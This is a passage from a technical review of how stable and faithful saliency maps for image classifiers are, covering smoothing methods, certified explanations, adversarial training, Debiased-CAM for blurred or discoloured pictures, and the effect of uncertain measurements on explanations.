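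This formula does not include what the network's output depended on. A program that returned the same grey square for every picture would have $L = 0$, and its maps would be perfectly stable but useless. A faithful map of an erratic network, on the other hand, has to be erratic too. In the example from the previous section, $f(u,v) = u + 0.01\sin(1000v)$, the derivative in $v$ changes at a rate of up to 10,000, so any map that gives this derivative correctly over a whole ripple has an $L$ of at least 10,000.

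### Averaging the maps of noisy copies

The simplest way to make a gradient map more stable is to average it over many slightly different pictures. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, first showed why this might help. They changed a photograph so slightly that a person could not see the difference. The network's label stayed correct throughout, but the derivatives at a single pixel fluctuated sharply. Their method adds random noise to $n$ copies of the picture, computes a gradient map for each copy and takes the average:

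$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + z_k), \qquad z_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps when the noise had a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies. They judged the maps by eye, partly by whether the highlights stayed on the object, which tests whether a map is plausible. They left open whether the speckle they removed had accurately shown how the network decides.

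If the score changes by at most $G$ per unit of change in the picture, a map averaged over unlimited copies has an $L$ of at most $G/\sigma$. An average over fifty copies satisfies this bound only approximately. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2025) proves the equivalent result for noise added to a network's weights, and the same argument works for pixels.

The guarantee concerns stability alone. In the example, averaging with $\sigma = 0.005$ reduces the derivative in $v$ from 10 to less than 0.0001, which suits an input that hardly affects $f$. Now let the ripple be 5 high instead of 0.01:

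$$f(u,v) = u + 5\sin(1000v).$$

Moving $v$ from 0 to 0.00157 now raises the score by 5. But the averaged derivative in $v$ is still below 0.02, while the derivative in $u$ is 1. The smoothed map is stable in both cases, and in the second it gives little weight to the input that matters most.

Noise also pushes pixels out of their valid range. A white pixel is already at the maximum, so about half of its noisy copies are brighter than any real pixel. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to about 12.6% of the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range values.

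Averaging does help against manipulated pictures. Dombrowski and colleagues could recover the original map from a manipulated photograph by increasing the noise. An attacker who expects this can target the averaged map directly, but they found that map much harder to manipulate than the ordinary one.

### Making the network smoother

The second defence proposed by Dombrowski and colleagues replaces every ReLU with the softplus curve, but only while the software computes the map. This has much the same effect as SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for many noisy copies of the image. The average slope of a ReLU over these copies is the share in which the unit is switched on, which rises gradually from 0 to 1, as the slope of softplus does. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the two methods give the same map for a one-layer network if the noise has a particular bell-shaped distribution. For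 deeper networks, they only observed that the maps look similar. Softplus needs one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one for every copy.

A one-layer network also shows what determines stability. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, consider a score $h(w \cdot x)$, a weighted sum of the pixels followed by a curved function $h$, and derive

$$\lVert M(x') - M(x)\rVert \;\le\; \sup|h''|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\;\lVert x' - x\rVert .$$

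For softplus, the largest value of $h''$ is $\beta/4$, so $L$ is at most $\beta\lVert w\rVert^2/4$. Halving $\beta$ halves this limit, and halving all the weights divides it by four.

Replacing the ReLUs with softplus after training means that the map describes a slightly different network. Dombrowski and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of about 1. At that value, softplus turns an input of 0 into 0.69, where a ReLU gives 0, so units that contributed nothing to the prediction can still affect the map.

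Training the network to be smoother can avoid this mismatch. If the picture changes by a small amount $\delta$, the gradient map changes by about $H\delta$, where the Hessian $H$ is the table of all second derivatives of the score. Adding the size of $H$ to the training loss therefore encourages stable gradients. This penalty requires a smooth activation function such as softplus, because the second derivative of a ReLU is zero everywhere except at the kink.

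$H$ has about 23 billion entries for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) used the exact penalty only on three tabular datasets. It also compared versions that need less computation, including one that estimates the size of $H$ and one that penalises only its largest eigenvalue. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a later paper from Dombrowski's group, tested the curvature penalty, softplus and weight decay, which keeps the weights small. Each made maps harder to manipulate, and combining them worked best. However, the penalty lowers the curvature at the training pictures and does not guarantee low curvature at new ones.

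### Certificates for individual pixels

Randomised smoothing can give a guarantee for a particular picture. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, apply it to any saliency method as follows:

1. Choose a percentage $K$. In any map, mark the top $K$% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
2. Make 100 noisy copies of the picture, with $\sigma = 0.15$, and mark the map of each copy in this way.
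3. Certify a pixel if the copies give enough evidence that it would receive the same mark more than 75% of the time. Leave all other pixels uncertified.

A pixel that 99 of the 100 copies mark as important gets a certificate, while one that only 60 mark as important does not. With 99.9% confidence, the certified marks then stay the same for any change to the picture whose length is less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.75) = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10 .$$

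Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values. The guarantee covers only the combined result from the noisy copies, so the original map can still change completely.

A radius of 0.10 is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, raising every value in a 224 by 224 colour picture by one of the 255 steps gives a change of length 1.5, far outside the radius. The largest change that Ghorbani and colleagues allowed in their attacks, 8 steps in every value, has a length of about 12. The certificates are mathematically sound, but they do not cover attacks of that size. A larger radius requires more noise or a stricter threshold, and Anani and colleagues could then certify fewer pixels for most methods.

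They tested twelve saliency methods on five ImageNet networks, using 100 pictures. For maps computed at the pixel level, they could certify almost nothing for Integrated Gradients or gradient times input. RISE, which covers random parts of the picture and records how the output changes, gave the best results, and layer-wise relevance propagation came second.

Anani and colleagues also found a real case like the grey square. They could certify more pixels in gradient maps computed at the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 than in maps from almost any other method, but these gradient maps showed nearly the same grid pattern for every picture. This is probably because in ResNet-18, as in ResNet-50, the score has the same derivative at every cell of an activation map.

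To test whether certified pixels were in the right place, Anani and colleagues joined four photographs of different classes into a square. They then measured how many of the pixels certified as important for one class lay in the photograph of that class. The gradient maps from the last layer did about as well as chance. Yet deleting the highest-ranked pixels in these maps sharply reduced the network's confidence. Anani and colleagues suspect that deleting pixels in a regular grid damages the picture enough to confuse the network, whatever the grid covers.

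### What smoothing costs

Ye and Farnia studied the price of Gaussian smoothing, the kind used in SmoothGrad. Their terms differ from those used so far. By stability they mean that the map changes little when the network has different training data, and by fidelity they mean that the smoothed map stays close to the unsmoothed one. They proved an upper limit on the instability that falls towards zero as $\sigma$ grows, and an upper limit on the loss of fidelity that rises with $\sigma$:

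$$\text{fidelity error} \;\le\; \Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt{m}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of pixel values and $\Lambda$ depends on the network's weights. The formula follows because random noise of strength $\sigma$ in $m$ values has an average length of at most $\sigma\sqrt{m}$, and $\Lambda$ limits how much the gradient changes per unit of length. This limit on the gradient cannot hold for an ordinary ReLU network, because its gradient jumps at the kinks.

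The experiments matter more than the two upper limits, because the errors themselves may not move in opposite directions even though their limits do. Ye and Farnia trained one ResNet-50 on 500,000 ImageNet photographs and another on 500,000 different ones, then compared the two networks' maps for the same test pictures. They measured structural similarity, where 1 means identical, and the overlap between the 500 highest-ranked pixels in each map (the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one set). The noise was 15% of the pixel range.

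| Method | Similarity, plain | Similarity, smoothed | Overlap, plain | Overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.874 | 0.886 | 0.127 | 0.221 |

Smoothing doubled the overlap for gradient maps, but only to 12%, so most of the top pixels still differed between the two networks. The similarity fell slightly for Grad-CAM. The smoothed maps also moved steadily further from the originals as the noise increased.

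Whether that distance is a loss depends on how good the original map was. Ye and Farnia treat the unsmoothed gradient as the truth, which suits someone who wants to debug one particular network. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) instead measures how well a map predicts the change in the output when the picture changes. It proves that, under certain assumptions, smoothing can make a map both more stable and more faithful by this measure. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the properties people want from explanations, cites this result alongside a finding that smoothing can drastically reduce faithfulness.

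The two results are compatible because each gradient is accurate for a different size of change. In the earlier example of a ripple of height 0.01, if $v$ rises from 0 to 0.0001, the plain gradient correctly predicts an increase of about 0.001, while the smoothed gradient predicts almost none. If $v$ rises from 0 to 0.5, the plain gradient predicts an increase of 5, but the actual change cannot exceed 0.01, so the smoothed gradient is nearly right. The choice of $\sigma$ in SmoothGrad therefore determines which size of change the map describes.

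### Adversarial training and sparser maps

Adversarial training repeatedly searches for the small change to each training picture that most increases the loss, then trains the network on the changed picture. Its purpose is to keep the prediction steady, and it doesn't directly constrain the map. The gradient maps of networks trained this way still tend to be sparser, with high scores on fewer pixels.

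Bhusal and colleagues compared ordinary training with adversarial training, and also with adversarial training of a network that has an extra smoothing block after its first block of layers. The extra block blurs each activation map, mixes the blurred maps and adds the result to the originals. The datasets were Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class part of ImageNet. For sparsity they used the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels score the same and approaches 1 if a single pixel has the whole score. They also calculated the *relative output stability*,

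$$\max_{x'}\;\frac{\big\lVert \big(M(x)-M(x')\big)/M(x)\big\rVert}{\lVert S(x)-S(x')\rVert},$$

where $x'$ ranges over nearby pictures with the same label, $S$ stands for the class scores, and the division by $M(x)$ is done pixel by pixel. Lower values are better. Apart from accuracy, the results are averages over 1,000 test pictures that all three networks labelled correctly.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Gini, gradient map | Output stability, gradient map | Output stability, Integrated Gradients |
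|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 7.26 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 9.19 |
| | With smoothing | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 4.25 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 4.48 |
| | With smoothing | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 5.56 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 5.60 |
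| | With smoothing | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 5.57 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and worsened output stability in every comparison. In this table, smoothing recovers only part of the lost stability, and almost none for gradient maps on CIFAR-10, although Bhusal and colleagues write that it restores stability. (A second table in the paper gives 4.16 instead of 4.36 for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, which would be better than ordinary training.) On ImageNette, blurring with a mean or median filter worked better than both the Gaussian blur and ordinary training.

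Adversarial training also probably did not make the maps less stable in the usual sense. When the researchers added random noise to the pictures, the maps of adversarially trained networks changed less than those of ordinary ones, and smoothing improved them further. The output measure divides the change in the map by the change in the class scores, which adversarial training is meant to keep steady, so the ratio can rise even when the map changes less. For example, it is 1 if the map and the scores both change by 0.5, but 1.5 if the map changes by 0.3 and the scores by 0.2. Sparse maps also contain many values close to zero, and dividing by those can inflate the result. The measure may therefore have worsened partly because the networks' outputs became steadier and their maps sparser.

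Bhusal and colleagues then asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate gradient maps for 20 pictures from 1 to 5. Their average ratings for whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision were 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. Their average ratings for whether the map made them trust the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, respectively. When they saw all three versions side by side, 58% found the smoothed one easiest to understand.

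Like other human ratings, these measure plausibility. The pictures came from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, where both adversarially trained networks were about ten percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one. So the sharper maps made people trust the less accurate classifiers more, though the difference in accuracy may not have been apparent in the 20 pictures they saw.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, offer a theory of why the maps become sparse. Adversarial training usually lets each pixel value change by at most $\varepsilon$. To raise the score as much as possible, an attacker raises every value with a positive derivative by $\varepsilon$ and lowers every value with a negative one. For small $\varepsilon$, the score then rises by about

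$$\varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right| .$$

Training a network to resist this attack therefore works like a penalty on the sum of the absolute gradients, a kind of penalty statisticians have long used to push small weights to zero. Suppose pixel A differs by 2 between two classes, pixel B differs by 1, and the scores of the two classes must differ by 1. Weights of 0.4 and 0.2 achieve this, since $0.4 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 1$, and an attack can then move the score by $0.6\varepsilon$. A weight of 0.5 on A alone also works and limits the attack to $0.5\varepsilon$, so the network is safer if it ignores B.

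Their theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks that separate two classes. As the number of training examples and units grows, and $\varepsilon$ and the weight decay shrink at matching rates, the trained networks approach a classifier that has the lowest possible expected loss and, among all such classifiers, minimises the average sum of absolute gradients plus a measure of complexity. The theorem applies to a variant of adversarial training that matches the standard procedure only for particular loss functions. Experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet showed the predicted pattern in deep networks. As a control, Lunk and colleagues trained networks against attacks limited by their total length instead of the change per pixel. This did not make the maps sparser, which supports the proposed mechanism.

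According to the theory, the gradient should be zero for many pictures and sparse for those near the boundary between the classes. A sparse map may therefore accurately show that the network uses few pixels, but the map for a picture far from the boundary may be blank, as in the saturation problem.

### Faults that smoothing leaves in place

A shortcut can produce a perfectly stable map. Suppose the score for "horse" is three times the strength of a copyright tag plus the strength of a mane. The gradient is 3 for the tag and 1 for the mane in every picture, so SmoothGrad returns the same values however much noise it adds. The map is also faithful to the classifier, and a certificate would only confirm that the tag ranks first.

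Adversarial training changes the network, possibly for the worse. If pixel A in the example above belongs to the tag and pixel B to the horse, the network most robust to attack relies on the tag alone, because the tag is the stronger signal. This fits the earlier finding that adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features.

Smoothing does not reliably remove highlights that come from the saliency method. Grad-CAM scores are never negative, so averaging over noisy copies of the image cannot cancel a highlight on an area the network cannot use. A background pixel that the network subtracts to remove the effect of lighting also keeps its score, because its derivative is the same in every copy.

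Stability helps against manipulation only if the attacker alters the picture rather than the network. Heo and colleagues altered networks so that their maps always highlighted the frame of the picture, and such maps can be very stable. Adding a multiple of one corner pixel to every class score also creates a false highlight. Smoothing preserves this highlight because the added gradient is the same in every picture.

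Slight sensor noise resembles the noise that SmoothGrad averages over, so SmoothGrad should reduce its effect on the map. Blur and wrong white balance usually change a picture far more, and in a consistent direction that averaging over random noise does not cancel. They may also change which parts of the picture the network uses. If they do, a map that stayed the same would be wrong.

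## Errors in the input image

Unlike adversarial manipulations, input errors such as blur and wrong white balance are not chosen for their effect on the saliency map. They can also make the network give the wrong label, but the map is most likely to mislead when the label is still right.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish random noise from systematic error, which shifts images in a consistent direction. For example, a camera with the wrong white balance turns every picture orange.

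They also study blur added on purpose, for example to protect the privacy of people who pass a wearable camera. This blur is meant to hide faces, not to alter the map, so it is more like the blur from an unfocused lens than like an attack.

### Should the map explain the blurred photograph or the sharp scene?

In the blurred photograph from Zhang and colleagues, the map for "fish" may highlight the man even if the saliency method works perfectly. Imagine that one filter responds to scales and has a weight of 1 for "fish", and another responds to the outline of a person and has a weight of 0.3, because people often hold fish in the training photographs. Blur removes the fine pattern of the scales but hardly affects the large outline:

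| Photograph | Highlight on the fish | Highlight on the man | Score for "fish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 1 × 4 = 4 | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 | 4.9 |
| Blurred | 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.3 × 2.9 = 0.87 | 1.27 |

The label stays the same if every other class scores less than 1.27. Both maps correctly show what produced the score, even though the man is less than a quarter as bright as the fish on the sharp photograph's map and more than twice as bright as the fish on the blurred photograph's map.

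One can ask for a map that shows what the network used in the blurred photograph, or for a map that shows what it would have used in the sharp scene. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, write this choice as two formulas. Let $f$ be the model, $g$ the output that the explanation implies, $x$ the true input and $\epsilon$ the error. The explanation can aim for

$$g(x+\epsilon) \approx f(x+\epsilon) \qquad\text{or}\qquad g(x+\epsilon) \approx f(x).$$

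The argument for explaining the blurred photograph is that the network classified that photograph. If the map highlights the man, a viewer learns that the label rests on weak evidence and that a man without a fish might get the same label. A developer learns that the network depends on fine texture and fails to find the fish without it. A map of the sharp scene would not show either of them this.

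The argument for explaining the sharp scene is that most people look at a saliency map to learn about the scene. Someone checking the label of a blurred picture needs to know where the fish is. Zhang and colleagues argue that a highlight on the man may lead this person to think a correct label is wrong. Hancox-Li's point that measurements have limited precision also supports their view, but strong blur goes well beyond a margin of error because it removes information the network needed.

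Zhang and colleagues judge saliency maps against the sharp scene, though they grant that the maps of damaged images "truly reflect the model reasoning". For a network that has not been retrained, that seems a decisive reason to judge the map against the damaged image instead. If blur has wiped out a fish's scales, a map that highlights the fish shows evidence the network did not have. Such a map may still be useful as a guide to the scene, but it does not explain the prediction. A map can do both only if the network is retrained to find the fish in the blurred image, which is what Zhang and colleagues tried to do.

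### How Debiased-CAM works

Their method, Debiased-CAM, starts with an ordinary network trained on undamaged pictures. Grad-CAM makes a map of each picture for its correct label, and these become the reference maps. The researchers then damage a copy of every picture by a known amount $b$, such as a certain strength of blur, and train a new network on the damaged copies. Besides naming the class, this network has two extra tasks. Its Grad-CAM map has to match the reference map of the undamaged picture, and it has to estimate how badly the picture is damaged. The loss adds up the errors on all three tasks:

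$$L = L_y(y,\hat y) + \omega_M\, L_M(\tilde M,\hat M) + \omega_b\, L_b(b,\hat b).$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $\tilde M$ is the reference map, $b$ is the true amount of damage, and hats mark the network's predictions. $L_y$ is the usual classification cross-entropy, $L_M$ and $L_b$ are mean squared errors, and the two factors $\omega$ weight the extra tasks.

A Grad-CAM map can be trained because it is computed by ordinary arithmetic on activations and derivatives. Zhang and colleagues build this arithmetic into the network as three fixed layers, so backpropagation can pass through them and adjust the filters whenever the map deviates from the reference.

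The usual remedy for damaged pictures is fine-tuning, or further training on such pictures with the label loss alone. This does little to correct a map once the label is right. If the network labels the blurred photograph "fish" with a probability of 0.99, the label loss is only 0.01, even if the probability comes entirely from the pixels showing the man. Debiased-CAM adds a map loss, which would still be large in this case.

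Estimating the damage helps because the amount of blur in a picture is unknown when the network is used. During training, each picture gets a random amount of damage, so one network learns to handle many levels. Zhang and colleagues also trained versions for a single known level, and these did slightly better on blurred objects.

The reference maps come from the ordinary network, so nobody has to outline objects by hand, but the method depends on that network. Zhang and colleagues assume that the reference maps are correct and recommend that people check them. If the ordinary network recognised horses by a copyright tag, Debiased-CAM would train the new network to highlight the tag in blurred pictures too.

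Debiased-CAM retrains a network to match a target map. Heo and colleagues used similar retraining to make maps misleading, but Debiased-CAM uses a better target. A network might therefore learn to highlight the fish while its output still depends on the man. Zhang and colleagues warn that somebody could use their kind of retraining to make an unfair model look fair. In their experiments, the retrained networks also classified damaged pictures better, which suggests that the networks did learn to use more of the information that remained after blurring. A more direct test would be to cover the fish in the blurred picture and see whether the label changes.

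### Measuring agreement with the reference map

Zhang and colleagues measure how well a map $M$ agrees with the reference map $R$ by the Pearson correlation of their pixels,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (M_i-\bar M)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (M_i-\bar M)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}},$$

where the bars stand for averages. A value of 1 means that the maps have the same pattern, 0 that they are unrelated, and a negative value that one tends to be dark where the other is bright. Take a reference map of four cells with a 1 in the first cell and 0 elsewhere. A map that highlights the first and second cells equally gets a correlation of 0.58, and a map that highlights only the second gets −0.33. The measure takes missed regions and false highlights equally seriously. It ignores overall brightness, so a map that is half as bright everywhere still gets 1.

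For a retrained network, a saliency map's agreement with the reference map is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the reference comes from a different network that was given a different picture. Both networks could also highlight the middle of a photograph, where the object usually is, but use different features there.

### Five simulations

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on five combinations of task and image damage. Four involved classifying images or predicting their attributes, and the other involved captioning. All the main experiments started from an Inception v3 network pretrained on ImageNet.

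| Task | Pictures | Damage | Agreement with the reference maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (ImageNette) | 13,395 | Blur | Debiased-CAM's gain was up to 6 times that of fine-tuning |
| Activities seen by a wearable camera (NTCIR-12) | 44,902 | Blur | Fine-tuning gained less than 44%, Debiased-CAM up to 229% |
| Captions (COCO) | 123,287 | Blur | Low for all networks; Debiased-CAM gained up to 224% |
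| Activities seen by a wearable camera (NTCIR-12) | 44,902 | Colour temperature | Fine-tuning made it worse, Debiased-CAM improved it |
| Outdoor scenes (TransAttr) | 4,584 | Day to night | Fell for all networks, least for Debiased-CAM |

In general, stronger damage made the networks perform worse and their maps agree less with the references, and Debiased-CAM reduced both effects. The gains marked "up to" are the largest across all levels of damage, so typical gains were smaller.

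The wearable camera provides the more realistic test of blur because it moves with its wearer and records bystanders, although the researchers added the blur themselves. They repeated this test with VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Xception, and found that the more accurate networks produced saliency maps closer to their reference maps, even under strong blur.

The results were much weaker for captions. Even with the slightest blur, which had a standard deviation of one pixel, the ordinary network's maps agreed poorly with the references. Zhang and colleagues suggest that captioning is harder than classification, and that the map loss has little effect on the filters because its gradient must pass back through a long chain of words. Another possibility is that the reference maps were unstable, in which case matching them somewhat better would not necessarily mean that the network's explanations had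 improved.

The colour experiment is the clearest example of a map that gets worse while the predictions do not. Zhang and colleagues made pictures more orange or more blue by multiplying each pixel's red, green and blue values by different factors. They took 6,600 kelvin, the light of an overcast sky, as neutral. Orange shifts did more harm than blue ones because they changed the pixel values more, but both did less harm than blur.

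Fine-tuning on these discoloured pictures barely changed how well the network recognised activities, but it made the network's maps agree less with the references. Zhang and colleagues think that the discoloured pictures were too similar to the originals to teach the network anything new about the labels. A developer who judged the fine-tuning by accuracy would have released the network without noticing that its maps had changed. Debiased-CAM improved both the predictions and the maps. When trained on many colour shifts in both directions, it also performed better on pictures with normal colours.

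This experiment shows that saliency maps can change even when accuracy stays steady. It does not prove that fine-tuning made the maps less faithful. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the maps may have changed because the network learned to use other parts of the image. The new maps might then describe the fine-tuned network correctly and still disagree with the reference.

For the outdoor scenes, the researchers blended a daytime and a night-time photograph from the same fixed camera, pixel by pixel:

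$$I = (1-\rho)\, I_{\text{day}} + \rho\, I_{\text{night}}.$$

The picture shows day at $\rho = 0$ and night at $\rho = 1$. The network had to recognise attributes such as "snowy", "sunny" and "dawn or dusk". The daytime map is a doubtful reference here, because darkness is real evidence about whether a scene is sunny or shows dusk, not a camera error. A change in the map as night falls may therefore be justified.

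In pilot tests, snow, fog and frost changed the maps moderately, random noise and image compression changed them little, and shifts in brightness and contrast hardly changed them. The main experiments all used Grad-CAM. Zhang and colleagues expected strong blur to do more harm to detailed maps, such as those of Integrated Gradients, because these tend to follow edges.

### Damaged microscope pictures of malaria

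Medical pictures often come from poor equipment. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026) trained four networks (ResNet-18, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV3 and a vision transformer) to detect malaria parasites, using 27,560 pictures of single blood cells. All four reached an accuracy of about 96%, with no statistically significant differences.

They then took 100 pictures that a network had labelled correctly, half of which showed infection, and damaged them in three ways. Gaussian noise changed every pixel at random, salt-and-pepper noise changed up to 30% of the pixels to black or white, and blur averaged each pixel with its neighbours.

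Their main finding about the predictions is that confidence falls faster than accuracy, which would be useful because low confidence could warn a clinician before the labels go wrong. Their detailed results support this for moderate salt-and-pepper noise but not for the heaviest Gaussian noise:

| Network | Confidence, undamaged | Accuracy and confidence, 5% salt-and-pepper noise | Accuracy and confidence, heaviest Gaussian noise |
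|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.5% | 100%, 93.4% | 73%, 85.4% |
| MobileNetV3 | 97.4% | 98%, 94.8% | 70%, 73.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 96.5% | 100%, 87.0% | 51%, 68.7% |
| Vision transformer | 97.1% | 99%, 95.6% | 57%, 82.6% |

Accuracy on the undamaged pictures was 100% because of how the researchers chose them. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, the transformer was right only slightly more than half the time, but its average confidence was still 82.6%.

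That figure is also impossible under the paper's definition of confidence, the probability a network assigns to the correct label. With two classes, this probability is below 50% whenever the network chooses the wrong label. If the network chooses the correct label 57% of the time, its average confidence can be at most $0.57 \times 1 + 0.43 \times 0.5 = 0.785$. Kanamugire and Djoumessi probably recorded the probability of whichever label the network chose. In that case, the transformer was confidently wrong on many pictures, which is the outcome they consider most dangerous.

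The study tested saliency maps made with Grad-CAM, Score-CAM, Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP that uses gradients. It left the transformer out of the main comparison because these methods were designed for convolutional networks. It measured how much a map had changed by calculating the rank correlation between the maps of the undamaged and damaged pictures.

For Grad-CAM, this correlation stayed above 0.9 under mild damage and fell as the damage increased. Under mild Gaussian noise ($\sigma = 0.05$), the map still highlighted the same region, but more faintly and over a wider area. Under the heaviest noise ($\sigma = 0.5$, or half the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1), the highlight moved far from its original place. The maps from EfficientNet-B0 changed most. For every network except ResNet-18, the correlation was already falling under moderate Gaussian noise, a level the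 researchers consider plausible in a poorly equipped clinic.

No method withstood severe damage to the image, and Kanamugire and Djoumessi stress that the maps got worse at levels of damage where predictions often remained accurate. A clinician could then see a correct label, high confidence and a plausible map, with no sign that the map had changed. They compare averages, so their results do not show how often the map changed while the label stayed right. They also write that the stability of the maps closely followed the networks' confidence, so lower confidence would give some warning of an altered map.

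They also compared each map with the map of the undamaged picture, so the correlation measures how much the map changed, not how faithfully it describes what the network was using. They tested faithfulness separately, by adding and removing patches of the picture in order of score, and all four methods did better than a random order. But they started from undamaged pictures, and the same test on noisy ones could have shown whether the altered maps were still faithful. Because the rank correlation covers all pixels, it also counts changes among thousands of unimportant ones, and few viewers would notice those changes.

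Blur changed the maps much less than random noise did, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. Kanamugire and Djoumessi suggest that blur preserves the parasite's coarse shape, which the networks mainly rely on. Blurring a fish loses more information because it erases the scales. The amounts of damage also differed between the studies, so neither gives a general ranking of blur and noise.

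They recommend sending a case to a human expert when confidence is low or the picture is visibly poor, and never using the map as a second check in poor conditions. The networks were confident under heavy noise, so measuring picture quality seems safer than relying on confidence. All their pictures came from a single institution and showed one species of parasite in cells already cut out of the slide.

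### Showing or suppressing uncertain scores

An explanation can take input error into account when someone knows roughly how large the error may be. *Show or Suppress?* examines two ways to do this, using tables of measurements rather than images.

Wang and colleagues predicted the quality of red wines from five chemical properties. They explained the predictions with LIME, in whose linear model each property contributes its weight times its reading. An error in the reading passes straight into this contribution:

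$$w\,(x \pm \epsilon) = wx \pm w\epsilon .$$

If alcohol has a weight of 2 and a reading of 10 ± 0.5, its contribution is 20 ± 1. The squares of independent errors add up, so contributions with uncertainties of 1 and 0.75 give a total uncertainty of 1.25. Wang and colleagues estimated the spread by drawing many hypothetical readings from the range of possible errors.

One remedy is to show the uncertainty beside each contribution. The other is to suppress it, which means making the explanation depend less on uncertain readings. For this they added a penalty to LIME's fitting procedure:

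$$\sum_{x} c(x)\,\big(f(x)-g(x)\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_d \big(\sigma_d\, w_d\big)^2 .$$

The first sum fits the explanation $g$ to the model $f$ at sample points near the wine, and $c(x)$ gives nearer points more weight. The second penalises large weights on readings with a large uncertainty $\sigma_d$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. In one example, the contribution of an uncertain alcohol reading fell from 2.5 to 1.3, and that of an uncertain reading for vinegar taint shrank from −1.2 to −0.5. The contributions of the more certain readings for sulphates and sulphur dioxide rose from 0.5 to 0.7 and from 0.9 to 1.4, respectively.

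Suppression can make an explanation unfaithful. Suppose two readings always rise and fall together in the sample, and the model's output is twice the first. Any two weights that add up to 2 then fit equally well. If the first reading is twice as uncertain as the second, a very small penalty leads to weights of 0.4 and 1.6, although the model doesn't use the second reading. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may remain sensitive to an input with a reduced weight in the explanation. They therefore also tried adding the penalty to the training of the model, a neural network explained with Integrated Gradients. The model itself then relies less on uncertain readings, but this requires access to its training.

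They measured success by the *expected faithfulness distance*,

$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\Big[\big(f(x)-g(x+\epsilon)\big)^2\Big],$$

the average squared difference between the model's output for the true readings and the output implied by the explanation for noisy ones. In a simulation with errors in alcohol and vinegar taint, suppression was more likely to reduce this distance below that of the ordinary explanation without noise when the ordinary explanation had been poor to begin with. If it had been accurate, there was little room for improvement. The two forms of suppression also gave similar explanations. Because the formula compares noisy explanations with the output for the true readings, it already assumes that an explanation should describe the undamaged case. It also checks only the total, so it would not notice that the weights of 0.4 and 1.6 credit the wrong reading.

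Wang and colleagues then asked online participants to accept or reject wines with the system's help, and analysed the answers of 131 of them. Each participant judged 15 wines with each of two versions of the system. Showing the uncertainty of the contributions increased the time per wine from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds and did not improve decisions compared with the ordinary explanation. Suppression raised the average number of correct decisions from 12.6 to 13.9 out of 15, and average trust from 1.35 to 1.92 on a scale from −3 to 3.

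The evidence that suppression increased trust and perceived helpfulness is stronger than the evidence that it improved decisions. The paper's closing summary credits suppression with better decisions and greater confidence, but the paper is more cautious when it compares its results with its hypotheses. With suppression, participants' wine scores were not significantly closer to the truth than with the ordinary explanation. The system's prediction also fell on the correct side of the threshold for every wine, so anything that made people follow the system would have improved their decisions. If the system had sometimes been wrong, the same increase in trust could have done harm.

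Suppression changed neither the measurements nor the model, but one of twelve people interviewed said it would eliminate the uncertainty in the measurements and make the system more accurate. Wang and colleagues recommend suppressing moderately, showing the remaining uncertainty, and keeping the original explanation available for comparison.

It is unclear how well this method would work for photographs. One could dim the highlights on damaged pixels or show a second map of their uncertainty. But the wines had three reliable readings that could substitute for the two uncertain ones, while blur and wrong white balance usually affect the whole picture. The method also needs an estimate of the error, and a camera with the wrong white balance does not supply one. Debiased-CAM estimates the damage from the picture itself, which worked well for blur but less well for blue shifts, because these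 were hard to tell from normal colours.

### Tracing input uncertainty into the map

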